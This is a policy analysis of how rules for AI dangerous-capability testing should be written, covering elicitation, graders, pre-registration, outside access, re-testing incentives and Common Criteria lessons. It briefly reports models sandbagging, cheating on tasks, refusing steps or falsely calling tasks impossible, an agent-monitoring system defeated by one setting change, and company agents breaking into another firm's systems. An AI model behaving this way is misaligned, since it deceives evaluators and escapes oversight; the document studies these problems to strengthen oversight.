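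A small tuning set can also hide problems that evaluators could easily fix. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of tasks. Evaluators who tune on five tasks have only a 23% chance of seeing this failure, compared with over 97% if they tune on 72.

The suggested proportions leave few tasks for the reported result. With 100 tasks, evaluators might explore with 4, tune on 72 and report on 24. They could then show that the success rate is below 20% only if the model solved at most one of the 24. The Network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set is what usually matters. A developer with 1,000 tasks could tune on 200 and report on the rest. A requirement should therefore set a minimum number of tasks for each purpose instead of a percentage.

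It should also specify random assignment. Otherwise, a developer could tune on the easy tasks and keep the hardest ones for the result.

### Checking the grader

Software can confirm that a model found a hidden string, but grading an attack plan or an explanation of a laboratory method takes judgement. Evaluators increasingly use another language model for that grading. When an evaluation is used to claim that a model can't do something, the main concern is that the grader will mark successes as failures. If a model succeeds on 22% of tasks and the grader misses a fifth of those successes, the reported score is 17.6%.

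The percentage of runs on which a grader agrees with humans can hide the grader's errors. If a model succeeds in 5 of 100 runs, a grader that marks every run as a failure agrees with the humans 95% of the time and misses every success. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, so perfect agreement scores 1 and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no statistic of this kind, and proposed an alpha of at least 0.80 when a score decides whether a product can be deployed. The papers were chosen to illustrate known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field, and there is no direct evidence that 0.80 is the right level for AI tests. A drafter could still start from 0.80 and add a separate limit on the share of successes that the grader misses.

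The Network recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample, but when successes are rare, such a sample contains very few of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises deliberately including every type of outcome, as well as cases that the automated tool did not flag. Ideally, the human graders shouldn't see the automated grades or know what result the researchers expect. If the evaluators switch grading models, they have to repeat the check.

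### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't show why a model failed. Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI, NIST and METR, ran ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that models had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway.

A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed many with different wording. The researchers then had a language model classify each transcript. On 400 samples, it scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. They later widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include models wrongly claiming that a task was impossible, and compared the classifier with the same human labels again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using fresh transcripts for this second comparison, because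 a definition adjusted to fit one set may work less well on another.

Evaluators can't read every transcript from a large test, but they can choose the ones likely to reveal a problem. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. These are the most useful for checking a claim that a model can't do something. Suspiciously short successes are good to check for cheating.

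Automated review costs money, and a language model reading transcripts can make mistakes, just as a grader can. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. This seems right for refusals and crashes, but less certain for a model that underperforms on purpose without leaving any sign in its reasoning.

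### Registering the plan

These rules are worth little if the developer can write them after seeing the results. *Pre-registration* means recording the plan for a study before collecting the data. Many countries require it for clinical trials because drug companies used to hide unwelcome findings, and psychologists have adopted it for similar reasons. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose it for AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. Two of them work at the EU's AI Office, though the proposal isn't official.

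In their procedure, evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan and register it before running the tests. They can still change the plan, but must record and justify each deviation. A reader can then see, for example, that the evaluators planned 100 tasks and reported 80.

A developer can register the scoring rules at the start even if evaluators have to work out elicitation by trial and error, because the prompts and scaffold can stay open during tuning. It adds the final protocol to the record after tuning ends and before anyone runs the reserved tasks. The record has to be kept somewhere the developer can't alter it, such as with the regulator.

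Registration prevents a developer from choosing the most convenient result, but it can't make the reported result reliable. METR already had a standard rule for cheating when it tested Sol, and it still didn't trust the number the rule produced. The registered plan therefore also needs to define when a test is inconclusive, for instance when unresolved cheating or crashes could change the verdict. An inconclusive test should have the same consequence for the developer as a failed positive control.

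## Reporting, access and independent re-testing

A registered plan can still be a weak one. The developer in the running example could register a bare-prompt test, run it exactly as planned and report 5%. Somebody outside the company then has to notice that the test was weak, or show what a stronger one finds. A requirement can make this easier by forcing the developer to publish its protocol, giving outsiders enough access to test the model properly, or having someone test the model again.

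### What the developer has to report

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria for grading the report that a developer publishes with a new model. The report earns a full point for meeting a criterion completely, half a point for giving the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. These are the criteria that reveal most about elicitation:

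| Subject | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether one was identical to the released model, and whether safeguards were on | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and whether the evaluators tried to get past them | How hard they tried or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results |
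| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data, how the team designed its prompts, sampling settings, and limits on tokens or time |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that nobody tried any | Clearly labelled figures, or an explanation for not trying |

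A report can earn half a point for its elicitation methods without stating a token budget, even though the budget is one of the settings that affect results most. A regulator that uses these criteria should treat the right-hand column as the minimum.

The last row is the most useful for exposing a weak test. In STREAM's fictional sample report, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and the evaluators keep the best of five answers. A reader can see that the first number is far from the model's limit. The developer in the running example would have to report 5%, 18% and 40% side by side only if it had formally run all three tests. It could instead say that it tried no other conditions because time was short, and that explanation would still earn full credit.

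The criteria on safeguards address the possibility that a version that rarely refuses may score lower than the safeguarded one. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training a model not to refuse can also make it less capable. A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability should therefore test both versions and use the higher score.

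STREAM also addresses companies' security objections to reporting. A company may leave dangerous details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for what it saw.

But STREAM grades only the reporting. It says that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluations in it are highly flawed. It also says that extending the standard to hacking evaluations should be fairly simple. With that extension, an honest one-page description of the bare-prompt test could earn full marks on every row of the table.

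### What the score is supposed to prove

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators recommends that every report state which claim the set-up was meant to test and what evidence there is that the result is valid, which makes it harder to present a weak test as a strong one. The claim may be about what a model can do under strong elicitation, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models.

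A bare prompt can support a comparison between models if every model gets the same one, but not a claim about the most a model can do. For that claim, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. If a rule makes developers label each result as a comparison or a maximum, a developer that reports 5% from a bare prompt has to either admit that the figure is only a comparison or make a claim that its own protocol contradicts. Making that claim is risky under a law like California's SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

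OpenAI also advises evaluators to call a score a lower bound if it was still rising when they ran out of budget. In one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A lower bound can't show that a model is below a threshold, so a developer that has to use this label can't claim that its model lacks the capability until it tests further.

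Another suggestion is to report the expected cost of each success. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack and each attempt costs $10, an attacker pays an average of $200 per success. This describes the same result as a 95% failure rate but sounds much more worrying. The calculation applies only where the model might succeed on another try, not where it always fails the same tasks.

OpenAI wrote this as voluntary guidance, and its list of details to report is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". A rule that copied those words would let the developer decide which settings to withhold.

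### When nobody acts on the report

Evaluation Cards, the tool Reuel and colleagues used to find the missing settings described earlier, collects public results and shows what each one leaves out. Developers omit more when reporting on their own models than outsiders do. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders included 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers included none. For tests of agents, no result from either group included both the evaluation plan and its limits. The tool relies on leaderboards and standardised records, so it may miss settings that a company mentions only in a long PDF.

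The tool shows general readers a plain warning, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks because they want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. A developer therefore loses nothing by leaving a field blank unless a customer, journalist or regulator cares.

Disclosure hurts a developer that runs a weak test only if someone reads the report, recognises the weakness, has the power to respond and uses that power. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all four is about 6%. In the running example, full effort would then be cheaper than the basic agent only if the developer's total loss when all four happen exceeded about $85 million.

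A drafter can remove two of those steps by making the consequence of an incomplete report automatic. A rule could provide that a score doesn't count towards an inability claim if the report omits the token budget, number of attempts, tools or model version. Nobody would then have to argue about whether the omission was serious. A weak test would still count under this rule if the developer described it completely.

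### What each level of access allows

An outsider who suspects that a test was weak may want to try fine-tuning or a better scaffold, but whether they can depends on the access the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before it. The last column of the table applies these levels to the test mechanisms that a requirement might name.

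| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts, answers and written reasoning; a version that rarely refuses; filters switched off | System prompt, the deployed model's tools, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Fine-tuning; making a password-locked control; calculations from token probabilities |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; control over sampling | Run-time settings, a detailed description of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days | Inspecting or steering the model's internal activity; rebuilding the developer's private scaffold; reading its test transcripts |
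| AL3, white-box | Internal activity; gradients, which show how each part of the model affects its output; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines | Scaffold design, full internal reports and transcripts, more about the training data | More than 20 business days | None of the mechanisms above |

A requirement that "outside evaluators shall fine-tune the model" therefore has no effect if the developer has to provide only AL1 access. The evaluators can't fine-tune the model with that access, and the developer hasn't withheld anything it had to provide. A drafter who requires outside evaluators to use a particular method also has to require the access that method needs.

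An ordinary customer account falls short of even AL1. Its filters stay on, and its usage limits may prevent evaluators from running enough attempts, so a low score may reflect the product's safeguards more than the model's ability.

A short testing period can also rule out a mechanism. UK AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build a custom scaffold, adapt their methods or rerun failed tests. If a rule requires a purpose-built scaffold but evaluators get only one week, they will probably use whatever they built for the previous model. A trial with human users needs only black-box access, but recruiting participants and running the trial could easily take longer than 20 business days.

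Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short test. Token probabilities show directly how likely the model is to give a certain answer, so evaluators don't have to sample it hundreds of times. But extra time can't replace fine-tuning if a skill appears only after the model is fine-tuned.

The main objection to deeper access is security. An evaluator might work out details of a model's design from its token probabilities, or use a version without refusals to plan an attack. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and logging what evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible because companies have offered outsiders fine-tuning and token probabilities before. In January 2026, they found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access.

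AL2 therefore looks like the right minimum for testing a severe risk. In the sandbagging game that UK AISI led, fine-tuning exposed the one model that the testers had been ready to deploy. In the paper's interpretation, which is not the AI Office's, AL2 also matches the "state of the art" under the EU Code, and AL1 matches "best practice". This still gives an evaluator a concrete list to ask for when a developer claims that the access it provides is "adequate".

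### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a newer arrangement, in which outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the system misidentify an agent's activity and stop monitoring it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

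METR and Redwood Research carried out the second assessment at OpenAI, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The visit grew from two days to six. The team had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, but it couldn't query the model involved.

Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks, laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. These commitments are voluntary. The two assessments so far examined how the companies monitor and control their own agents, and neither repeated a dangerous-capability test.

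Embedded evaluators could still be very good at catching a weak test. The developer in the running example already knew from informal trials that its model could reach 40%. An outsider with an API account would have to rediscover this at great expense, whereas an embedded evaluator might find it in an elicitation log or hear about it from an engineer. But staff may say less when evaluators are around, or move sensitive discussions to channels they can't see.

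The terms of the visit determine whether anyone else learns what the evaluators found. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on its incident, except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. Some agreements might also let the developer block publication. Employers in New York similarly paid for bias audits and then kept them private. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

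If a developer chooses when each assessment happens, it can invite evaluators when it expects good results. Inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and British restaurants make unannounced visits for this reason. Surprise matters less for a capability test, because a company can't easily change what a released model can do. It is more important to stop the developer from choosing which of its models evaluators re-test.

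### How the chance of a re-test changes the choice

The earlier cost model shows how much re-testing a regulator needs. A developer that runs a weak test and reports a score below the threshold now faces this total:

total = C + r × d × (L + P)

C is still the cost of the developer's own test. The probability that someone re-tests the model is r, and the probability that a re-test finds that the model crosses the threshold is d. If a re-test finds this, the developer bears L, the loss it tried to avoid, plus a penalty P for its misleading result.

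With the earlier invented figures, the basic agent costs $60,000 and L is $5 million. Full effort costs $5.4 million in total, and the developer pays no penalty because it reported the capability itself. The table shows how large P must be for full effort to be cheaper.

| Chance of a re-test (r) | Chance that it finds the capability (d) | Combined chance | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | $54.3 million |
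| 50% | 90% | 45% | $6.9 million |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | $0.9 million |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | $48.4 million |

Re-testing every model with a poor protocol deters developers about as little as re-testing one in ten models with a good protocol. A law that requires annual outside tests but doesn't say how thorough they must be could therefore achieve very little. A regulator may do more good by spending its re-testing budget on fewer, stronger tests.

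A detailed report helps the regulator identify models that look under-tested, which raises r for the developers most likely to have run a weak test. Better access raises d. Raising either number has little effect if the other is close to zero.

If the re-test comes so late that the developer has already avoided half of L, the penalty in the second row has to rise by $2.5 million. Re-testing before or soon after release avoids this problem.

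A fixed penalty gives the developer no reason to improve a weak test slightly, because it pays the same amount whether it reported 5% or 18%. The penalty could grow with the gap between the developer's score and the re-test's. Suppose it is $100,000 per percentage point and the combined chance is 45%. The bare prompt, which scores 35 points below the re-test's 40%, then costs about $3.8 million in total, and the basic agent costs about $3.3 million, so the developer prefers the basic agent. Above roughly $312,000 per point, it prefers full effort.

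Such a penalty has to ignore gaps that chance could explain. It should also ignore gains from techniques that appeared after the original test, so that careful developers aren't penalized for other people's progress.

### Tasks that the developer hasn't seen

Re-testers need their own tasks, because a developer that knows the tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact. OpenAI also recommends private or newly written tasks, because models may have seen the answers to public ones. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can log each task the first time an evaluator uses it, so the evaluator needs either a supply of new tasks or a server the developer can't monitor.

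A small set of withheld tasks can expose a large gap between a model's reported and actual performance. Suppose the developer reported a score of 5%, and a re-tester using full effort gives the model 20 new tasks of the same difficulty. If the model can solve only 5% of such tasks, it has about a 2% chance of solving four or more. If it can solve 40%, the chance is about 98%. Checking a reported score of 18% takes many more tasks, because a model at that level would solve at least four of the 20 about half the time.

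Secret tasks do not improve elicitation. A model tested without tools will fail them as it fails the public ones, and the re-test will appear to confirm the developer's result.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator also has a reason to cut costs. Suppose a developer pays a fixed fee of $150,000 for a re-test, and the three protocols cost the evaluator what they cost the developer. The evaluator keeps $148,000 if it uses the bare prompt and $90,000 if it uses the basic agent, but loses $250,000 if it makes a full effort. An honest firm might therefore choose the basic agent and report 18%, which would put the developer in a position like the one in the last row of the penalty table.

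Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for more contracts. They recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid payments that depend on the result. These conditions are sensible, but an evaluator can meet all of them and still choose a cheap protocol, because a client who has to delay a launch may hire someone else next year.

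A stronger arrangement would have the regulator choose the evaluator and pay it from a levy on developers. The payment should cover the cost of a stated protocol, so that the evaluator doesn't lose money by doing more work. The evaluator should also have to pass the same positive controls as the developer. Few organisations are currently qualified to do this work, so it is hard to rotate evaluators or exclude everyone with past ties to a developer. A regulator may have to accept some of those ties, provided the evaluators disclose them.

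Current rules leave most of this open. The EU Code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", but the developer arranges for them. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether they complied with one section of the bill. That section requires them to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

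The Illinois audit clause doesn't set a method, and it has the auditor check compliance rather than whether the model is dangerous. Under the least demanding reading, the developer hires an auditor who checks that the framework exists and that the company followed it. If the framework promises only "appropriate capability assessments", the auditor could confirm from records that the bare-prompt test took place and approve it without running the model.

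## When named procedures become a checklist

A requirement that names mechanisms, sets minimums and fixes the scoring can run to many pages. Critics of such rules expect developers to work through the list and stop looking for dangers it doesn't cover.

Industry made a similar argument while the EU was drafting its Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls many of the draft's measures overly prescriptive and warns that they would lock in practices that are still changing fast. It objects to fixed terms of access for outside evaluators and to compulsory six-monthly reports, which it expects to divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork, and it asks for outcome-oriented measures instead. But for security, it asks the drafters to defer to existing technical standards. These include NIST's SP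 800-53, a very long catalogue of security controls, so the disagreement is partly about who writes the details.

### From assurance levels to prescribed tests

Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, has long used prescribed tests. An accredited laboratory tests the product, a national body reviews the laboratory's work, and more than 30 countries recognise the certificate. Patel (2026) reports in *SoK*, a study of how these evaluations fail, that they take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

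Laboratories used to grade every evaluation by Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL). A higher level meant deeper scrutiny, but the vendor wrote the test plan, and the laboratory measured coverage against the vendor's description of the product. This gave vendors some of the freedom that an outcome-only requirement gives an AI developer.

In September 2012, the committee that runs the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) decided to rely more on *protection profiles*. A profile lists the security requirements for one category of product, and its supporting documents prescribe how to test them. CCRA's *Vision Statement* gives the aim as "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results". CCRA reports that all member nations accepted the idea, but two objected to recognising certificates not based on a profile only up to the second assurance level.

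The US scheme dropped the levels and now requires *exact conformance*, which means that the laboratory tests every product in a category against exactly the requirements in the same profile. *as you like it*, an undated post by the testing laboratory atsec, reports that the share of evaluations using a profile rose from under 5% to over 70% in ten years. About 30% used exact conformance.

Cost was one reason for the change. A reader commenting on atsec's post *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) pointed out that, under the old process, laboratories sometimes evaluated products that vendors no longer sold. Gerald Krummeck, who wrote the post and headed atsec's German laboratory, opposed the change and argued that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". He compared evaluators to doctors, who may start with a checklist but shouldn't diagnose only the diseases on it.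 Laboratories sell this kind of judgement, so he had an interest in defending it, but later experience supports part of his warning.

### What complete coverage missed

Patel tested network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. His study uses that experience and public records to sort common failures into nine classes, but doesn't estimate how often each occurs.

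Under the profiles, every requirement has a prescribed test and the laboratory runs them all, so coverage is "nominally complete". In practice, some requirements get much less testing than others. For example, many devices must both accept encrypted connections and start them. Evaluators can easily test how a device accepts connections, because they start each one from a separate machine and can vary every setting. It is harder to test how the device starts connections, because it may not let evaluators control the settings. Patel sometimes had to copy the test tools onto the device.

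Other requirements describe what the device should do when a part fails. Evaluators often can't cause the failure from outside, so they test a modified version that no customer will use. The prescribed tests also check one requirement at a time, which misses problems that appear only when two features interact. Checking every pair would be impractical, since a profile with 100 requirements has 4,950 pairs. As a result, assurance is "thickest where testing was easiest", and the certificate doesn't show which areas those were.

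AI evaluations could easily develop the same problem. Software can score question sets and capture-the-flag challenges cheaply, while tests of long autonomous projects or hands-on laboratory work need people. A developer could spend most of its effort on the automated tests and still meet every requirement. To prevent this, a drafter can set a separate minimum for each dangerous capability and have the developer report the effort it spent on each.

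Searching for unknown flaws was even harder to prescribe, and Patel observes that nobody can write a step for finding one. In profile-based evaluations, the laboratory looks up publicly known weaknesses and tests the ones that might apply, assuming an attacker with limited time and standard equipment. Attackers defeated one certified payment terminal by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to an internal connection.

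The older approach also left gaps in coverage, because vendors wrote the test plans, and researchers found a serious cryptographic flaw called ROCA in chips certified at high assurance levels. Evaluators also catch false claims with the prescribed tests. For example, if a vendor lists 12 encryption methods, an evaluator who tries each one may find that only nine work. Without data comparing the products certified under each approach, it isn't possible to say which approach made them safer.

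### How a minimum becomes a maximum

Common Criteria also has a rule that discourages evaluators from going beyond the list. It appears in *Collaborative Protection Profile for QQQQ* (2015), a template for supporting documents from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme ("QQQQ" stands for the product type). A product that gets through every prescribed activity is expected to pass, and an evaluator who wants to fail it anyway has to justify why the activities weren't sufficient for that product.

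This is reasonable for vendors, who need to know what they have to do. In an AI evaluation, it would wrongly put the burden of proof on the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator completes every named step but notices that the model kept giving up just before the end of its tasks. The developer would be entitled to a favourable verdict unless the evaluator could explain why the steps had failed. A drafter can avoid this by stating that the named steps are necessary but not sufficient to establish an inability claim, and by letting evaluators return an inconclusive result.

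### Where the objections hold

Critics are right that a developer can carry out a named procedure badly. A minimum of 1,000 training examples rules out an hour of fine-tuning on a dozen, but the developer could have a weak model write all 1,000. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the quality of such examples matters more than their number. Still, wording that names no procedure would let the developer skip fine-tuning, while a poor training run at least leaves records for an auditor to check. A named procedure can also make a test sound more thorough than it was, as "vulnerability analysis" does to buyers who imagine skilled attackers working for weeks. Tying the minimum to what the training achieved, or requiring a positive control, reduces this danger.

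Lists also go out of date. A list written for chatbots might name careful prompts and worked examples, and a developer could follow it today without giving the model any tools. Common Criteria has had a similar problem, when a profile assumed a self-contained device but the product was software that depended on another computer. UK AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a law takes two years to amend, the time horizon could grow by a factor of about 34 before the law is updated.

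An outdated minimum still rules out anything weaker. It does harm mainly when a regulator or court treats it as all the law requires. A drafter can guard against that by keeping a general duty alongside the list, such as "and any other widely available method likely to raise the score". This duty is as vague as the EU Code's "state of the art", but it only has to cover methods that appeared since the last revision.

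A developer can also prepare for a test that it knows in advance, as truck-engine makers did for the emissions cycle. Patel advises vendors to run the published Common Criteria tests before the laboratory does. A vendor that finds a broken function this way will usually fix it, so the preparation improves the product. But in an inability test, a developer could prepare by training its model to fail. The tasks therefore need more secrecy than the mechanisms, since knowing that evaluators will use tools and 50 million tokens gives a developer no easy way to hide a capability.

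The cost objection is stronger for small developers. In the running example, the cheapest test under the mandatory list with minimums cost $200,000, which is 0.2% of a $100 million training budget but 20% of a $1 million one. Minimums should therefore apply only to models that could plausibly be dangerous, and the exemption should depend on something an outsider can check. The EU Code's safety chapter already covers only a handful of companies. Standardisation in Common Criteria was meant to save money, and small AI developers may also find it cheaper to follow a clear list than to work out what "adequate" means.

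Minimums can also take time away from better work. If a team has 20 days and the fixed tests take 18, it has two days left to try anything new. A quota of engineering hours, like the one considered in the EU Code's second draft, makes this worse. Minimums for tokens, attempts or results are less restrictive, because a team that meets them faster can spend the time it saves on other tests.

### Designs between a fixed list and an open duty

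The designs below fall between writing a fixed list into law and leaving everything to the developer. Each keeps part of the list fixed. The numbers in the sample wording are illustrative.

| Design | Sample wording | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | "The developer may replace fine-tuning if the regulator has accepted evidence that the new method works at least as well." | A comparison study for the developer, and expert staff to judge it |
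| Revisable guidance | "Evaluators shall use the mechanisms in the regulator's current guidance." | A permanent expert team, and less certainty for developers |
| Expiry date | "The minimum is 50 million tokens per attempt until the end of 2027, then 100 million unless the regulator sets another figure." | Regular reviews, and wasted computing if the increase proves unnecessary |
| Open-ended search | "After the fixed tests, two evaluators shall spend ten working days looking for ways to raise the score." | 20 person-days per evaluation, with results that are hard to compare |
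| Partly undisclosed tests | "The regulator shall publish the mechanisms and sample tasks but withhold the scored tasks." | A steady supply of new tasks, and security for them |

An equivalence clause should require anyone who wants to depart from the named method to prove that the substitute is equivalent. Common Criteria has a rule close to this. Under NIAP's template, a laboratory may change or skip a prescribed activity only in rare cases and with the certification body's approval. An AI clause also has to define what counts as proof. Otherwise, a developer could try both methods on 20 tasks, solve ten with the named method and seven with its own, and cite the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof of equivalence.

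Proving that the new method is not much worse takes more tasks. If both methods really solve a share p of the tasks, and the clause allows the new one to be worse by at most a margin m, then approximately

tasks per method = 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / m²

The factor of 6.2 corresponds to a 5% risk of accepting a method that falls short by the full margin and an 80% chance of approving an equally good one. If p is 50% and the margin m is 10 percentage points, the developer needs about 310 tasks per method, and with a margin of 5 points it needs about 1,240. Using the same tasks for both methods usually reduces these numbers. The regulator should decide whether to approve a method before the official test, because a developer that can ask for approval afterwards will choose whichever method produced the lower score.

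Revisable guidance has worked in Common Criteria, but it takes a lot of upkeep. NIAP issues numbered technical decisions that correct or interpret its profiles. One dealt with a requirement to store security logs locally, after a product turned out to have no local storage for them. The decisions Patel cites run from number 9 in 2015 to number 592 in 2021. If NIAP numbers them consecutively, it issued nearly 100 a year.

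Who writes the guidance also matters. atsec (2013) describes 18 months of work on a profile for operating systems. Participants agreed fairly easily on the basic security functions, partly by excluding useful ones that some products lacked, but found it "hard to impossible" to agree on how to test them. AI companies might similarly agree only on methods they all already use. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies help design evaluations that borrow the authority of technical standards, though that authority normally rests on consensus among subject experts. A regulator should therefore consult companies on its list but keep the final decision.

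Expiry dates force a regulator to revisit its numbers, but what happens after the deadline matters more than the date. If a minimum lapses, the rule becomes outcome-only again, and developers benefit from delaying the review. If the minimum rises automatically, a developer that thinks the increase is wasteful has a reason to bring evidence to the regulator.

Test results can expire too. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, so a customer who installs a security patch is no longer running the certified version. If every small change to an AI model voided its evaluation, developers might delay safety fixes, so the rule could allow a short repeat test for minor updates.

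Nobody can write a step for finding an unknown flaw, but an evaluation can include an open-ended search for one. In Common Criteria, the depth of that search depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time, and the vendor chooses the laboratory. The EU Code already requires some open-ended testing but doesn't specify how much. A drafter can set the search time and the evaluators' qualifications, require a log of every idea they tried, and have someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. These requirements don't guarantee a good search, but they make a token one-day search easy to recognise.

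Secret tasks are harder to train against, but their errors may also go unnoticed for longer, so a developer should be able to challenge a task after the test. If the regulator has to reveal the task to settle the dispute, it then needs to write a new task.

### Principles now, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed argument for waiting before writing detailed rules. It compares a principle such as "drive at a reasonable speed" with a rule such as a 70-mile-an-hour limit. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they go out of date faster and can encourage box-ticking. Regulators can write a principle before anyone knows exactly what companies should do.

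Schuett and colleagues choose the level of detail separately for each requirement, and for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. They would already make reporting duties quite specific, because regulators know what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. For model evaluations, they recommended in 2024 that legislation, regulation and voluntary standards all stay "rather abstract for now", because best practices did not yet exist and developers knew better than governments which elicitation techniques worked on their own models. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build expertise. The authors expected the approach to become more rule-based over time.

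Their point about elicitation still holds for individual prompts and scaffolds, since the best ones differ from model to model. But a company's inside knowledge justifies letting it do better than a public baseline, not worse. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible for a full safety case, but a regulator can reject a bare-prompt test more easily by pointing to a number than by arguing about what is adequate.

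Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that developers' incentives could support either principles or rules, because companies might interpret principles in their own favour or game rules. For dangerous-capability tests, self-serving interpretation seems the greater risk, because the cheapest test also tends to produce the result the developer wants. They accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions don't hold.

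One of their examples supports prescribing the test. They cite car crash testing as a field that sets broad safety objectives instead of test procedures, but the early US airbag standards specified the crash test dummy and left the car's design to manufacturers. An equivalent AI standard would specify how to test a model and let developers train it however they like.

More knowledge doesn't always lead to more rules. US nuclear regulators started with detailed rules but began moving towards principles in the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that those regulators initially knew more than the industry, which isn't true of AI regulators.

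In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) also warn that rigid standards could be harmful in a field that changes this quickly. They propose a permanent EU taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards current. The practices they suggest for external validity still include fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompt engineering, so they evidently see no conflict between naming mechanisms and revising them often.

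### Is there enough evidence for minimums in 2026?

A minimum requires evidence that raising a setting improves the result, and an outsider must be able to check it, but people don't have to agree on the best possible test. The three main areas of dangerous-capability testing are at different stages of meeting that standard.

| Area | Ready for a minimum | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Tokens per attempt, number of attempts, working tools and memory, released model version | Amount of fine-tuning |
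| Biological | Attempts on written questions, tests with and without safeguards, number of people in a trial | Length of a trial, prior training for participants, choice of laboratory tasks |
| Autonomy | Working tools and memory, a baseline scaffold, scoring rules for cheating | The tasks themselves, especially the longest ones |

The case is strongest for cyber, where UK AISI's tests showed that a larger token budget lets models complete much longer tasks at modest cost. Performance was still improving at 50 million tokens, so that figure is defensible as a minimum, but testing at that budget doesn't show that a model has reached its limit. Most of this evidence comes from one institute's private tasks, which is a reason to give that minimum an early expiry date.

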